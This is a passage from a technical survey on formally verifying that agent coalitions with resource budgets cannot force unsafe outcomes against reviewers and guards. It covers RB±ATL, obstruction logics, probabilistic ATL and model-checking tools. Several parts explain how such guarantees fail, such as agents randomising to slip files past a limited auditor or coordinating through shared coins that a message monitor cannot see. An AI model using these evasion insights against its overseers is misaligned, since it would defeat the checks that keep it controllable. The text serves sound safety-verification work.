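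Profitable loops need more care when resources carry over. By repeating such a loop, the coalition can build up any finite amount of a resource, but not an infinite one. If the second goal requires one unit per step forever, any finite stock eventually runs out. The algorithm therefore marks the resource as "arbitrarily large but finite" and also tracks the actual amount, so that it can detect whether a later loop loses resources.

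By reversing the answer, an operator can use this fragment to show that a coalition cannot carry out a harmful plan with several stages. But the fragment cannot express that agents can finish their job and then have too little left to cause harm:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩^η F(done ∧ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩^↓F unsafe)

Nor does it help with the reviewer, since outsiders still act for free.

### Storing the defender's reserve in the states

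The most direct fix is to make the defender's remaining reserve part of the state. The original reviewer model has three states: no request, request pending, and unsafe. With a reserve of two units, each state has three versions, for 2, 1 and 0 units left, making nine states in total. The block action is available only if at least one unit is left, and it leads to a state with one unit fewer.

The backward algorithm for plain ATL then gives the right answer. The first round adds the state in which a request is pending and the reviewer has nothing left. The second adds the state before that request. Each further unit of reserve takes two more rounds, so the original starting state is added in round six. The coalition can still have a budget in the usual way, because RB±ATL only requires the outsiders' limits to be part of the model.

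The drawback is the size of the model. A defender with a reserve of K units multiplies the number of states by K + 1, and d defenders with separate reserves multiply it by (K + 1)^d. For a model that originally has 1,000 states:

| Defenders | Reserve | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 3,000 |
| One | 100 | 101,000 |
| Three with a shared reserve | 300 in total | 301,000 |
| Three with separate reserves | 100 each | 1,030,301,000 |

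The shared reserve is much easier to model, but it is safe only if the defenders can transfer resources to each other without using any up. Otherwise it lets a reviewer with no budget use another reviewer's, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. For coalitions, by contrast, a pooled budget is the cautious choice. Rounding is also reversed for defenders, so the modeller should round up the resources each defender's actions use and round down its reserve.

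If a defender can earn resources, its reserve may have no upper bound, and the model would then need infinitely many states. Bulling and Farwer describe a variant in which agents lose anything they hold above a fixed limit k, and prove that model checking is then decidable. Applying the limit only to defenders is cautious because it can only weaken them, but applying it to the coalition could make the check miss a dangerous action that requires saving more than k units.

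### Sharing a limited pool

In priced RB-ATL, all agents draw on a shared pool of resources that never exceeds its initial level, so a defender can find the pool empty.

In an example from Della Monica and colleagues, agent 1 uses one unit of the pool to move to a state where a condition p holds. Agent 2 can then make p false, but this also uses one unit. If the pool starts with exactly one unit, agent 1 can keep p true forever, because its move uses the unit agent 2 would need. If the pool starts with two or more, agent 2 can make p false. If it starts empty, agent 1 cannot make its first move. A larger pool can therefore take an ability away, so an operator who has found one size safe cannot assume that smaller ones are.

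If agent 2 is a guard, agent 1 has disabled it by emptying the pool. A model in which guards act without using resources cannot represent this kind of attack. But since outsiders have unlimited money in this logic, the model has to include a reviewer's own limited fund as one of the resources in the pool.

Della Monica and colleagues prove that checking priced RB-ATL is EXPTIME-complete. Their proof pairs each resource with a second one that rises as the first falls, so the two always add up to the same maximum. The first is then zero exactly when the second is at the maximum, so an action that requires the maximum amount of the second tests whether the first is zero. The problem remains decidable even with this test, because no resource can exceed the maximum. The resources can therefore simulate only a computer with fixed memory, and an algorithm can always determine whether such a computer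 halts.

### Defenders that pay to close a path

Obstruction logics describe a defender that uses limited resources to disable some of an attacker's options. *Obstruction Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and Malvone, 2023) introduced the first. The attacker moves through a graph in which each edge has a weight, the amount of resources needed to disable it. Before each move, the defender disables some of the edges that leave the attacker's current state, with a total weight of at most n, but must leave at least one open. The attacker then moves along an open edge, and the disabled edges become available again.

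Checking takes polynomial time. To see whether the defender can keep the attacker's next move within a set of good states, the algorithm adds up the prices of the edges that lead elsewhere. The defender can do it if the total is at most n and at least one edge to a good state remains. The algorithm repeats this step backwards from state to state to handle "always" and "eventually", as in plain ATL.

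Catta, Leneutre and Malvone apply the logic to an attack graph, in which each edge is one step of a cyberattack. The defender can make a step fail temporarily by reconfiguring the system, but this causes disruption. In their example with six states, the attacker has full control of a server in three states, and the defender learns the attacker's identity in one of them. A limit of 3 on the disruption per move is the lowest that guarantees that any attacker who gains control is eventually identified.

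The limit n applies to each move separately, so a reviewer with a limit of 1 can block one request per round forever. If the reviewer has only two units in total, the logic gives the same false assurance as free blocking. The logic suits defenders limited by their rate of work or by the level of disruption they can tolerate, but not those with a reserve that runs out. The graph also doesn't record how much a defender has already used, because only the attacker's moves change the state.

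Later versions vary who acts and when. *Coalition Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2025) lets several defenders act together, with a limit on the total resources each joint action uses, and model checking still takes polynomial time. In *Obstruction Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, one agent changes the model while the others act as ordinary ATL agents. *Timed Obstruction Logic* (Leneutre, Malvone and Ortiz, 2025) adds real-time constraints, which make model checking PSPACE-complete.

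In *On Angels and Demons*, Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026) make the changes permanent and let the defender remove edges anywhere in the graph, so it can prepare in advance. Suppose an attacker has to pass through five states in a row, the last of which has five dangerous exits and one safe one, and removing an edge uses one unit of the defender's resources. With a limit of one unit per step, the defender can remove one dangerous exit while the attacker is at each state and finish just in time. If removed edges came back after every move, the defender would have to remove all five dangerous exits at once, which would require a limit of five units per step.

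The 2026 paper also adds an opponent that creates links and has its own resource limit. In its main example, a computer system has a login page, an error page, a server and an administration module. A security engineer with a limit of 2 per step can permanently cut the two links to the administration module before a user reaches it. Suppose the user is on the error page, which has no exit, and an accomplice can add links. If the accomplice has a limit of 2, it can connect the error page to the login page and then the login page to the administration module, and the engineer cannot stop this. If the accomplice has a limit of 1, the engineer can keep the user out.

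These logics remain decidable because a finite graph has only finitely many possible sets of edges, and unused resources do not accumulate. But permanent changes make checking harder, since the algorithm has to consider many versions of the graph. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the logic allows only removing edges or only adding them, and Catta and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough if it allows both.

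## Partial information, chance and limits on planning

RB±ATL assumes that agents see the whole state, never act at random and can follow a plan of any length. Real agents see only part of the state, can act at random, and may be unable to follow a long plan. Leaving out a coalition's limits on sight and planning overstates its power, so if it cannot force an unsafe outcome in the model, it cannot force one in reality either. Leaving out random action understates the coalition's power, so it may be unable to force the unsafe outcome in the model even though it can make that outcome almost certain by acting at random. The effects are reversed for guards, whose job is to block the coalition, so a safety result may fail in reality if the model leaves out the guards' limits on sight and planning, but not if it leaves out their ability to act at random.

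### Acting on what an agent can see

Suppose a door has a red and a blue button. An outsider secretly decides which one opens it, and then an agent presses a button. The wrong button locks the door for good. The agent cannot tell the two possible states apart, so any rule it follows makes it press the same button in both, and it fails to open the door in one of them. If the open door is the unsafe outcome, plain ATL still counts the agent as able to force it, because each state has a button that opens the door.

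To capture this, the model gives each agent a an indistinguishability relation ~ₐ, where s ~ₐ s′ means that the states s and s′ look the same to a. Two histories look the same to a if they have the same length and match state by state in this sense. A strategy Fₐ is observation-based (most papers say "uniform") if

Fₐ(h) = Fₐ(h′) whenever h ~ₐ h′.

A coalition's strategy is observation-based if every member's part of it is.

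*Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) explains that adding a statement about knowledge to plain ATL does not have the same effect. The agent at the door knows that a winning button exists, since one exists in both states, but it doesn't know which button it is.

Observation-based strategies are a subset of all strategies, so if no strategy forces the unsafe outcome within the budget, no observation-based strategy does either. A cannot-force claim proved with full information therefore also holds for agents that see less. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) uses the full-information check as an upper bound on what agents can do. This check can raise false alarms, like the one at the door, but the operator does not have to know what the coalition can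 see, and the proof still holds if information leaks to the coalition.

An operator who wants fewer false alarms can check observation-based strategies directly, but must then make two choices. The first is whether a plan must succeed only from the actual starting state, as in the objective reading of ATL, or from every starting state that the members consider possible, as in the subjective reading. Suppose the red button is the right one when the model begins, but the agent cannot know this. The plan "press red" opens the door, so it counts as forcing under the objective reading but not under the subjective one. The objective reading is more cautious for a cannot-force claim, because the agent may follow the right plan by luck or because somebody told it to. It can also take less computation to check. For next-step formulas on fully listed models, He and colleagues place the objective version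 in P and the subjective version between NP and Δ₂ᵖ.

The second choice is how much memory to give the agents. Suppose the door opens if the agent presses red and then blue, and the panel looks the same throughout. An agent with a memoryless strategy acts only on its current observation, so it always presses the same button and never gets in. One that remembers its last action can open the door in two steps. A proof that covers only memoryless strategies therefore doesn't rule out unsafe outcomes forced by agents that keep notes.

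### Why memory makes the check undecidable

Alur and colleagues announced in their ATL paper that model checking is undecidable for agents with partial information and perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have observed. They relied on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. The first published proof came from Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. It needs only three agents and the formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok, which is true exactly if a given Turing machine runs forever. (A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving its head one cell at a time.)

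Agents 1 and 2 each observe a single fact, and agent 3 sees everything. Agent 3's choices create many possible runs. Each run represents either one cell of the tape or a border between two cells, so all the runs of a given length together describe the whole tape.

The agents' limited views keep neighbouring cells consistent when the head moves from one to the next. Agent 1 cannot distinguish the run for a cell from the run for the border on its right, and agent 2 cannot distinguish that border's run from the run for the next cell. If the head moves right, agent 1 has to take the matching action in the cell's run, and therefore also in the border's run. There, agent 2 has to respond with the same action, and therefore also takes it in the next cell's run, where the head now arrives. Any other choice leads to an error state, so the pair can avoid errors forever only if they simulate the machine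 correctly and it never halts.

The formula in this proof has the same form as the guards' formula, ⟨⟨guards⟩⟩G ¬unsafe. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two guards with different views of a system can keep it safe without talking to each other.

Several restrictions make the problem decidable again. One is hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves decidability for such cases.

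Alechina and Logan show that RB±ATL is decidable even with partial information and perfect recall if there is a diminishing resource, such as time, that limits the number of steps. Their search resembles the and-or search for full information, but its branches are not independent. It records the branches that have succeeded so far. When a new history looks the same to a coalition member as one in the record, that member must repeat the recorded action. If this fails, the search backtracks and changes the earlier choice, even though that choice worked on its own branch.

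The record may have to hold every sequence of states up to length k, where k is the largest amount of the diminishing resource in the formula. The problem is therefore in EXPSPACE, compared with PSPACE for full information, if a budget's size is measured by its value rather than its number of digits. The time bound grows only by a factor of |M|. Alechina and Logan's algorithm uses the subjective reading, but they note that it is easy to adapt to the objective one.

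### What a coalition knows together

Suppose an outsider sets a two-digit door code. Agent 1 sees the first digit and agent 2 sees the second. Whether they can open the door depends on who types and on what they can tell each other:

| Situation | Each acts on its own observations | They pool their observations | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each types the digit it sees | Can force | Can force | Can force |
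| Agent 1 types both digits | Cannot force | Can force | Can force |
| Nobody in the coalition sees the second digit | Cannot force | Cannot force | Can force |

The second row shows the effect of hidden communication. If the agents have a channel that the model omits, such as the timing of their actions or the wording of routine messages, the check on separate observations gives a false proof. (A later section covers experiments on such channels.)

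For the middle column, Dima and colleagues define a coalition's strategy as a function that takes the history of everything its members have observed between them and returns a joint action, as if a supervisor received all their reports and told each member what to do. The members act on distributed knowledge, which is whatever follows from their combined knowledge.

Model checking is decidable for this logic even with perfect recall. The coalition behaves like a single player with a partial view, so the algorithm can track the set of states that the player considers possible. The number of such sets is finite, though it may be exponential. The undecidability proof does not apply here because agents 1 and 2 could pool their observations and tell the runs apart.

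The cautious assumption is that coalition members pool their observations, just as they pool their budgets. A claim that holds for pooled observations holds however much the members communicate, and assuming pooling causes fewer false alarms than assuming full information. Pooling does not cover leaks from outside the coalition. If the person who set the code tells agent 1 the missing digit, only the full-information check, or a model that includes the leak, gives the right answer.

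Claims with several stages need more care because real agents may remember what their partners told them. In the logic of Dima and colleagues, however, the supervisor passes on instructions but no information, so agent 1 does not learn what agent 2 saw. When agent 1 later acts alone, it can use only its own observations.

A coalition can also force an outcome without noticing when it happens. If one of ten files is the only backup, an agent that deletes all ten one by one is certain to delete the backup, even if it cannot tell which file that is. Dima and colleagues count this as forcing, and their algorithm records when the goal came true in each run separately.

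Guards need the opposite treatment. Suppose an agent sends a stolen file through one of two channels. A reviewer who can't see which channel the agent chose can inspect one and must leave the other open. The claim that the agent cannot force the file out is true even if the agent is limited to observation-based strategies, because ATL lets anyone outside the coalition do anything, including guess correctly every time.

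If the check limits the reviewer to strategies based on its observations, the guards' formula exposes the problem, because no such strategy always works. With several guards, each should act only on its own observations unless they have a reliable way to share them. Whether guards limited in this way have a working strategy is undecidable in general, but finding one proves that they do, so an operator can begin by looking for simple memoryless strategies.

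### When a coin toss defeats the proof

Suppose the agent can try again after each failure. In each round, the agent picks a channel while the reviewer picks one to leave open. If the two choices match, the file gets out. Otherwise the reviewer blocks it and another round begins. Game theorists call this matching pennies.

The agent can never force a match. Whatever rule it follows, its outcome set includes the run in which the reviewer leaves the other channel open every time. But if the agent tosses a fair coin in each round, it has a one-half chance of a match whatever the reviewer does, since the reviewer chooses without seeing the coin. The probability of a match within n rounds is

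1 − (1/2)ⁿ = 1 − 2^(−n).

This is about 0.999 after ten rounds and 0.999999 after twenty. The cannot-force claim is true and protects almost nobody.

*With a little help from your friends* (2023) distinguishes sure winning, where every run succeeds, from almost-sure winning, where success has probability 1. ATL covers only sure winning. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) notes that a player who chooses each move with equal probability wins matching pennies almost surely. It also notes that a quadratic-time algorithm can find the states from which a player can win such games almost surely.

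Randomness helps the agent only because the reviewer has to choose without seeing the agent's channel. A reviewer that saw the channel first would block every attempt. The guards' formula is a good test for this weakness. It is false for the blind reviewer, and where it is true, the guards' plan works on every run, including those the coalition chooses at random.

Ruling out almost-sure success is not enough either. Suppose a guard can carry out only one audit. In each round, the agent chooses whether to send the file, and the guard simultaneously chooses whether to audit. If the agent sends during the audit, the guard catches it for good. If the agent waits during the audit, it can send the file in the next round because the guard has no audits left. An agent that sends with probability 0.001 in each round succeeds with probability at least 0.999, because the audit catches it with probability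 at most 0.001, and if the audit never comes, the agent is bound to send eventually. By sending less often, the agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, but never to exactly 1, because the guard could audit in any round in which the agent might send.

*Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) studies the gap between approaching the best probability of success and attaining it. In these games, the player who wants to reach a target can always get within any ε > 0 of the best probability but may be unable to attain it, whereas the player who wants to avoid the target always has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. Showing that an agent cannot leak a file with probability 1 is therefore useless as a safety guarantee, because the agent may still be able to leak it with probability arbitrarily close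 to 1. A safety claim needs a threshold well below the probability that would worry the operator.

### Claims with a threshold

Probabilistic ATL (PATL), which Taolue Chen and Jian Lu introduced in 2007, adds thresholds to the language. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥v[F unsafe] means that coalition A has a strategy under which the system becomes unsafe with probability at least v, whatever the others do. Nguyen and Rakib (2023), in *Formal Modelling and Verification of Probabilistic Resource Bounded Agents*, combine PATL with budgets in a logic called pRB-ATL. The claim that a coalition with budget b can bring about the unsafe outcome with probability at most 0.001 becomes

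¬⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩P>0.001[F unsafe].

The similar formula ⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩P≤0.001[F unsafe] means only that the coalition can keep the probability of an unsafe outcome at or below 0.001. It does not protect against a coalition that tries to make that outcome more likely.

Thresholds also matter when the system itself behaves randomly. Suppose a reviewer checks every harmful request but misses one in 100,000, and each request uses one unit of the agent's budget. The probability that at least one of n requests gets through is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ, which is 0.0009995 for 100 requests and 0.0010095 for 101. The minimal dangerous budget for a threshold of 0.001 is therefore 101. In plain ATL, the modeller has to treat chance as another outsider. The claim that the agent cannot force a harmful request through then holds for every budget, because the reviewer might never miss one.

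Kamiński, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2026), in *PSTV*, report a case of this kind in a voting model. A voter's ballot goes to candidate 2 with probability 0.7, and a coercer refrains from punishment with probability 0.7. The voter cannot guarantee both outcomes, so the ATL formula is false, but the PATL formula with a threshold of 0.4 is true because both occur with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

The budget in pRB-ATL is a hard limit, so every run with a nonzero probability must stay within it. Nguyen and Rakib contrast this with rPATL, an earlier logic that limits expected values. An agent that uses nothing half the time and 200 units the other half uses 100 on average, but it would break a hard limit of 100. Actions in pRB-ATL can only consume resources, so the logic does not cover a coalition that can repeat a loop of actions that produces more resources than it consumes.

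In Nguyen and Rakib's main example, two robots try to save a burning building. Detecting the fire uses one unit of electricity, and pumping uses one unit each of electricity and water. With two units of electricity and one of water, the pair can save the building at an early stage with probability 0.25. A third unit of electricity raises the probability to 0.74, because both robots can then detect the fire. With four units of electricity and two of water, it reaches 0.99. If saving the building at an early stage were an outcome to prevent and the probability threshold were 0.5, the minimal dangerous budget would be three units of electricity and one of water.

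The model-checking algorithm computes the highest probability V that the coalition can guarantee from state q with budget b and k steps left:

V(q, b, k) = max over m, min over m′, of Σₜ δ(q, m, m′)(t) · V(t, b − cost(m), k − 1).

Here m ranges over the joint actions the coalition has the resources to take, m′ ranges over the outsiders' replies, and δ(q, m, m′)(t) is the probability that the next state is t. When k reaches 0, V is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others. Without a step limit, the algorithm repeats the calculation until the values barely change. Nguyen and Rakib give a time bound of O(|φ|^(3r+1) · |S|³) for r resources and |S| states, again counting budgets by their value.

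This calculation can produce false proofs of safety. The definition of pRB-ATL allows random strategies, but the formula for V considers only one definite joint action at a time. In matching pennies, each choice fails against one of the replies, so the formula gives 0 for any number of rounds, while the correct value after n rounds is 1 − 2^(−n). A program that followed the formula would confirm that the game meets the 0.001 threshold, even though the coalition wins almost surely.

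The fix is to let the coalition choose m at random with the best probabilities, which a linear program can compute at each step. For matching pennies, the value V becomes (1 + V)/2 in each round, giving 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The original formula is correct when the two sides take turns and see everything, or when the coalition includes all the agents, as with the pair of robots.

### Private and shared coins

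In pRB-ATL, each coalition member randomises independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the members' separate probabilities. Members that share a secret random number can correlate their actions, which can give the coalition a higher probability of achieving its goal.

In *Dicey Games*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) compare private and shared coins in a version of matching pennies where a team wins a round if all its members and the opponent make the same choice. One player wins with probability 1/2. With private coins, two players win with probability 1/4 and three with probability 1/8. If all three share a coin, they always agree and win with probability 1/2.

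Partial sharing helps too. Suppose each pair of the three players shares a random number between 0 and 1 that the third cannot see. Each player then sees two numbers and says "heads" if both are at least α, and "tails" otherwise. All three say "heads" if all three numbers are at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three say "tails" if at least two of the numbers are below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. The opponent will pick the less likely outcome, so the team does best when the two are equally likely. This gives α³ − 3α + 1 = 0, so α ≈ 0.347 and the team wins with probability about 0.278. Brice and colleagues prove that no other strategy does better.

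The members can coordinate their actions using a random number agreed in advance. They need not exchange messages during the game, so a monitor that watches for messages would not detect this. The cautious model therefore treats the coalition as one player that randomises over joint actions.

This model also avoids a problem with private coins. The figure of 1/4 for two players assumes that the opponent knows their strategy and picks the best reply. An opponent that must commit first cannot hold them below 1/2, because they can both choose whatever the opponent is most likely to choose. A guard rarely knows the coalition's plan, so 1/2 is the figure to rely on.

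Combining chance with partial information makes checking harder still. Kamiński and colleagues report that checking PATL with partial information is Δ₂ᵖ-complete for deterministic memoryless strategies, PSPACE-hard for randomized memoryless strategies, and undecidable for strategies with perfect recall. Nguyen and Rakib report that the perfect-recall case is undecidable even for a single agent.

The modeller can still safely assume that the coalition has full information, but not that the guards do. Suppose an agent hides a file in one of two places and a guard then searches one of them. A guard with full information always finds the file, but a real guard misses it half the time. If the guard learns nothing between the two choices, the modeller can avoid this error by making them simultaneous.

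### Plans with a limited length

An agent may have a winning strategy that is too complicated for it to follow. Natural strategies model this limit by bounding the length of a strategy's description. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent goes down the list and performs the action of the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is always true, so some rule always applies. The strategy's complexity is the total number of symbols in its conditions, and a coalition's complexity is the sum over its members' strategies.

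Kamiński, Kurpiewski and Jamroga, in *NatSTV*, give an example with a voter who wants to vote for candidate 2 without the coercer finding out:

1. If you have not voted for candidate 2, do so.
2. Otherwise, do not show anyone your vote.

This plan has a complexity of 3, with one symbol each for "not", the fact about the vote and the condition that is always true. Its complexity stays the same however many other voters there are. The coercer's plan for punishing disobedience has to distinguish between voters, and the shortest version that Kamiński and colleagues found grows from 26 symbols for one voter to 1,831 for four.

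More complex natural strategies have conditions about the past, written as regular expressions, which are patterns that a sequence of states can match.

*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, December 2025) combines natural strategies with action costs in a logic called HumanATL[F]. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe now carries two limits, a complexity k for the plan and a budget b that cannot be refilled. Facts can also be partly true, with a degree between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. A coalition's ability is the highest degree it can guarantee. A safety claim about graded damage should set a low limit on the degree, since a coalition that can never cause damage of degree 1 may still cause damage of degree 0.9.

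Aruta and colleagues classify model checking as follows, measuring k and b by their value:

| Case | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Conditions about the current state, k and b fixed | In P |
| The same, k and b part of the input, one strategy operator | NP-complete |
| The same, any number of strategy operators | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Conditions about the past | In PSPACE |

The first case takes polynomial time because there are only polynomially many plans when k is fixed. The algorithm tries each one, removes the transitions that the plan rules out and checks what remains. But k appears in the exponents of the proof's upper bound on the number of plans, which is (number of facts and connectives)^(k²) · (number of actions)^k. With 30 facts and connectives and k = 5, the first factor alone is about 10³⁷, although the bound is loose.

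As with the NEXP result for compact descriptions, the NP result guarantees short evidence when a coalition can force an outcome, but not when it cannot.

A more basic problem is that the claim fails if the agents can plan better than the operator assumed. Suppose a door has eight lights, and an outsider decides which are on. The red button opens the door if an odd number are on, and the blue button opens it otherwise. The wrong button locks it for good. If conditions can use only "and", "or" and "not", any list of rules that always picks the right button has to mention the lights at least 64 times. With k = 60, the check correctly finds no plan. But an agent that can count needs only one short instruction, which is to press red if an odd number of lights are on and blue otherwise.

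The length of a plan thus depends on the language in which the agent can express it. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can express plans in a far richer language than lists of simple conditions. Length is also a poor measure of effort. A short plan may be very hard to find, but an agent that receives it from someone else only has to follow it. And short plans can be powerful, since a few rules are enough to exploit the profitable loop in the earlier two-agent example.

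For a coalition, it is therefore more cautious to set no limit on planning, which means using RB±ATL for the check again. Natural strategies are more useful for guards, especially human ones. If a reviewer can keep the system safe with a three-rule plan and the available budget, the operator has a procedure that a person can learn and follow. The budget has to cover every use of a rule, since one rule may apply many times.

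## Software that performs the check

Researchers have written several programs that check what coalitions can force. Of those described here, only an extension of MCMAS, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems, has a built-in method for budgets that agents can replenish without limit, and it allows just one resource. In *VITAMIN*, Ferrando and Malvone call MCMAS one of the most widely used tools for verifying strategies, but they find it hard to extend.

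### Storing sets of states as diagrams

A model with 50 yes-or-no variables has about 10¹⁵ states, too many to list. Symbolic model checking avoids listing them by storing each set of states as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Identical parts of the chart appear only once. The set of states where the first variable is true contains about half of the 10¹⁵ states, but its diagram has a single test.

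The door from the previous section has eight lights, and the red button opens it if an odd number are on. The set of states with an odd number of lights on has 128 members, and its diagram has 15 tests. The first light has one test, and each of the others has two, one for when the count so far is odd and one for when it is even. With 50 lights, 99 tests are enough.

The backward algorithm for plain ATL can work directly on these diagrams. Another diagram represents the transitions, with variables for the current state, the agents' actions and the next state. A few operations on the diagrams then compute Pre(A, Z) for all states at once, so the running time depends on the size of the diagrams and not directly on the number of states.

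The saving is not guaranteed and can depend on the order of the tests. For example, a diagram for the set of states in which two 20-digit binary numbers are equal needs 60 tests if it tests the digits in matching pairs, but more than a million if it tests all of the first number before the second.

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) compares the two approaches on a model of agents that operate a counter. The program took over 27 hours to check nearly 500,000 states when it listed them one by one. When it used diagrams instead, it checked more than three million states in under an hour and a half.

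### One set of states for each budget

The RB±ATL search gains little from binary decision diagrams because it runs forwards and examines one node at a time, each with its own resource balance and path. *Symbolic model checking for one-resource RB±ATL* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) gives a backward method for models with one resource.

The method keeps a set Xₖ for each budget k. This set will eventually contain the states from which the coalition can force the unsafe outcome with k units of resources. In each round, the method adds a state to Xₖ if the coalition has a joint action that uses c ≤ k units and leads to a state in X₍ₖ₋c₎ whatever the other agents do. If the action produces resources, c is negative, so the method checks the set for a higher budget.

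There must be a highest budget to consider, or the program would need infinitely many sets. Alechina and colleagues use the cap

largest joint cost × number of states.

If a coalition with unlimited resources can force the outcome, it can do so without visiting any state twice, so it never needs more than the cap. Every budget above the cap therefore gives the same set as the cap.

Suppose an agent has two actions in the start state apart from idling. Earning produces one unit and leaves the state unchanged. Attacking uses three units and makes the system unsafe. With two states and a largest cost of 3, the cap is 6, so there are seven sets, X₀ to X₆. All of them contain the unsafe state from the beginning, and the start state joins them as follows:

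| Round | Start state joins | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X₃, X₄, X₅, X₆ | The agent can afford to attack |
| 2 | X₂ | Earning raises the balance to 3 |
| 3 | X₁ | Earning raises the balance to 2 |
| 4 | X₀ | Earning raises the balance to 1 |
| 5 | none | The method stops |

The agent is dangerous even with no budget. A single run of the method gives the answer for every budget and every state.

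Alechina and colleagues state that the number of rounds is at most the number of states. This is too low for the example, which has two states and needs five rounds. A safe limit is the number of states times the number of sets, plus one, because every round except the last adds a state to at least one set. The running time is still polynomial in the size of the model if we measure costs by their value. Coarse units help here too by reducing the number of sets.

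For the guards' formula, ⟨⟨guards^b⟩⟩G ¬unsafe, the method instead starts with every state in each budget's set. Each round removes from each set the states that the guards cannot keep safe with that budget.

The method did not extend to several resources because nobody had a suitable cap. If one loop turns r₁ into r₂ and another turns r₂ into r₁, it is not obvious how much of either the coalition may need to hold at once. Alechina and colleagues related this to a hard problem about Petri nets, another form of vector addition systems. Even with a cap, the number of sets would multiply, so two resources capped at 1,000 units each would need about a million sets. Alechina and colleagues conjectured that no backward method of this kind exists for full RB±ATL. In 2025, Lemke and Bisping published a backward method that uses lists of minimal budgets and handles any number of resources, at least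 for a single reachability goal, but none of the model checkers below includes it.

### The 2015 experiments

Alechina and colleagues tested the method on an endless series of car races. Agents can pay $1 to upgrade their engine by one type and $1 to enter a race. A better engine always wins, and the prizes are $3, $2 and $1. With three engine types, agent 1 starts with the worst engine and needs $3 to pay for the two upgrades and one entry fee that guarantee it a win.

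If agents 1 and 2 pool their money, $1 is enough. Agent 2 enters races while agent 1 stays out. Second place pays $2, so each race brings in at least $1 more than it costs, and eventually the pair can afford agent 1's upgrades. This is another profitable loop, and checking agent 1 alone would miss it.

The table compares the run times, in seconds, of the new method and the older forward search. Alechina and colleagues stopped any run that reached three hours.

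| Engine types | Agent 1 alone, $1 short: older | New | Agent 1 alone, just enough: older | New | Pair with $1: older | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 37 | 0.8 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4,582 | 3.5 | 6,793 | 3.5 | 15 | 19 |
| 6 | stopped | 6.2 | stopped | 6.2 | 115 | 30 |

The runs that are $1 short matter most for safety because they prove that agent 1 cannot force a win. With five engine types, the new method was about 1,300 times faster than the older search on this task. The older search did much better on the pair, where it was faster up to five types. Alechina and colleagues report problem size in engine types, not states, so these times are hard to compare with those of other tools.

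Alechina, Logan and colleagues also extended MCMAS to RB-ATL, in which actions can only consume resources. In *Symbolic model-checking for resource-bounded ATL* (2015), they tested this version on simple problems of increasing size.

Alechina describes a case study of a wireless sensor network running the LEACH protocol. It used RB-ATL, with energy as the only resource, to check whether the node closest to the base station could complete all its rounds with 80 units of energy. The node could complete 11 rounds, which take 33 days, but not 13, which take 39. The second result is a cannot-force claim about a real protocol, although the operator wants the outcome that cannot be forced.

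### VITAMIN

VITAMIN is a newer model checker, written in Python, that runs in a web browser. Expert users upload a text file describing the model, choose a logic from a menu and type a formula. Other users answer questions about the number of agents, the states and the available actions, and the program builds the model from their answers.

Ferrando and Malvone (2025), in a demonstration paper also called *VITAMIN*, list ten logics that the tool supports, including ATL, RB-ATL, two obstruction logics and the version of ATL with natural strategies. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) reports twelve as of October 2025 and adds another. RB±ATL is not on the list of ten. VITAMIN can therefore check budgets that agents use up, but its published descriptions don't show that it can check budgets that agents can refill.

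The 2025 demonstration paper describes the tool as a prototype that lists states explicitly. The most recent description, Ferrando and Malvone's tutorial *Don't Trust Your Agents, Verify Them* (2026), reports that the tool also supports symbolic checking. The largest published test covers 50 states.

*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that checks HumanATL[F], the logic with short plans, non-refillable budgets and partly true facts. In nearly 1,000 trials, the program's answers matched those of an existing checker for the same logic without limits on plans or budgets.

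This program appears to count the resources used by each rule in a plan only once, even if the rule applies many times. A drone that moves right twice at 3 units of energy per move would then seem to use 3 units instead of 6. This would overstate what agents can do with their resources, which causes false alarms about a coalition but could produce a false proof that guards have enough energy. By default, the program also counts a formula as true only if its degree of truth is 1, so it would miss partial damage.

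### The STV family

STV (StraTegic Verifier), from the Polish Academy of Sciences, specialises in agents that see only part of the state. It reads a text file with one module per agent and combines the modules into a global model. It checks ATL formulas with one level of strategy operators, and users can add statements about what agents know. It does not model resource budgets. It considers only memoryless strategies, so a negative answer does not cover agents that remember earlier observations.

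Building the global model is often the slowest part of the check. *STV+FLY* (Kurpiewski, Kamiński and Jamroga, 2024) therefore builds only the parts the search needs, as it needs them. In tests on Selene, an electronic voting protocol, the full model with six agents had 81 million states and took 44 minutes to build. STV+FLY built only 1.1 million of them and finished in 14 seconds. With seven agents, it built 9.6 million states and finished in under seven minutes, while the standard method had not finished after three hours.

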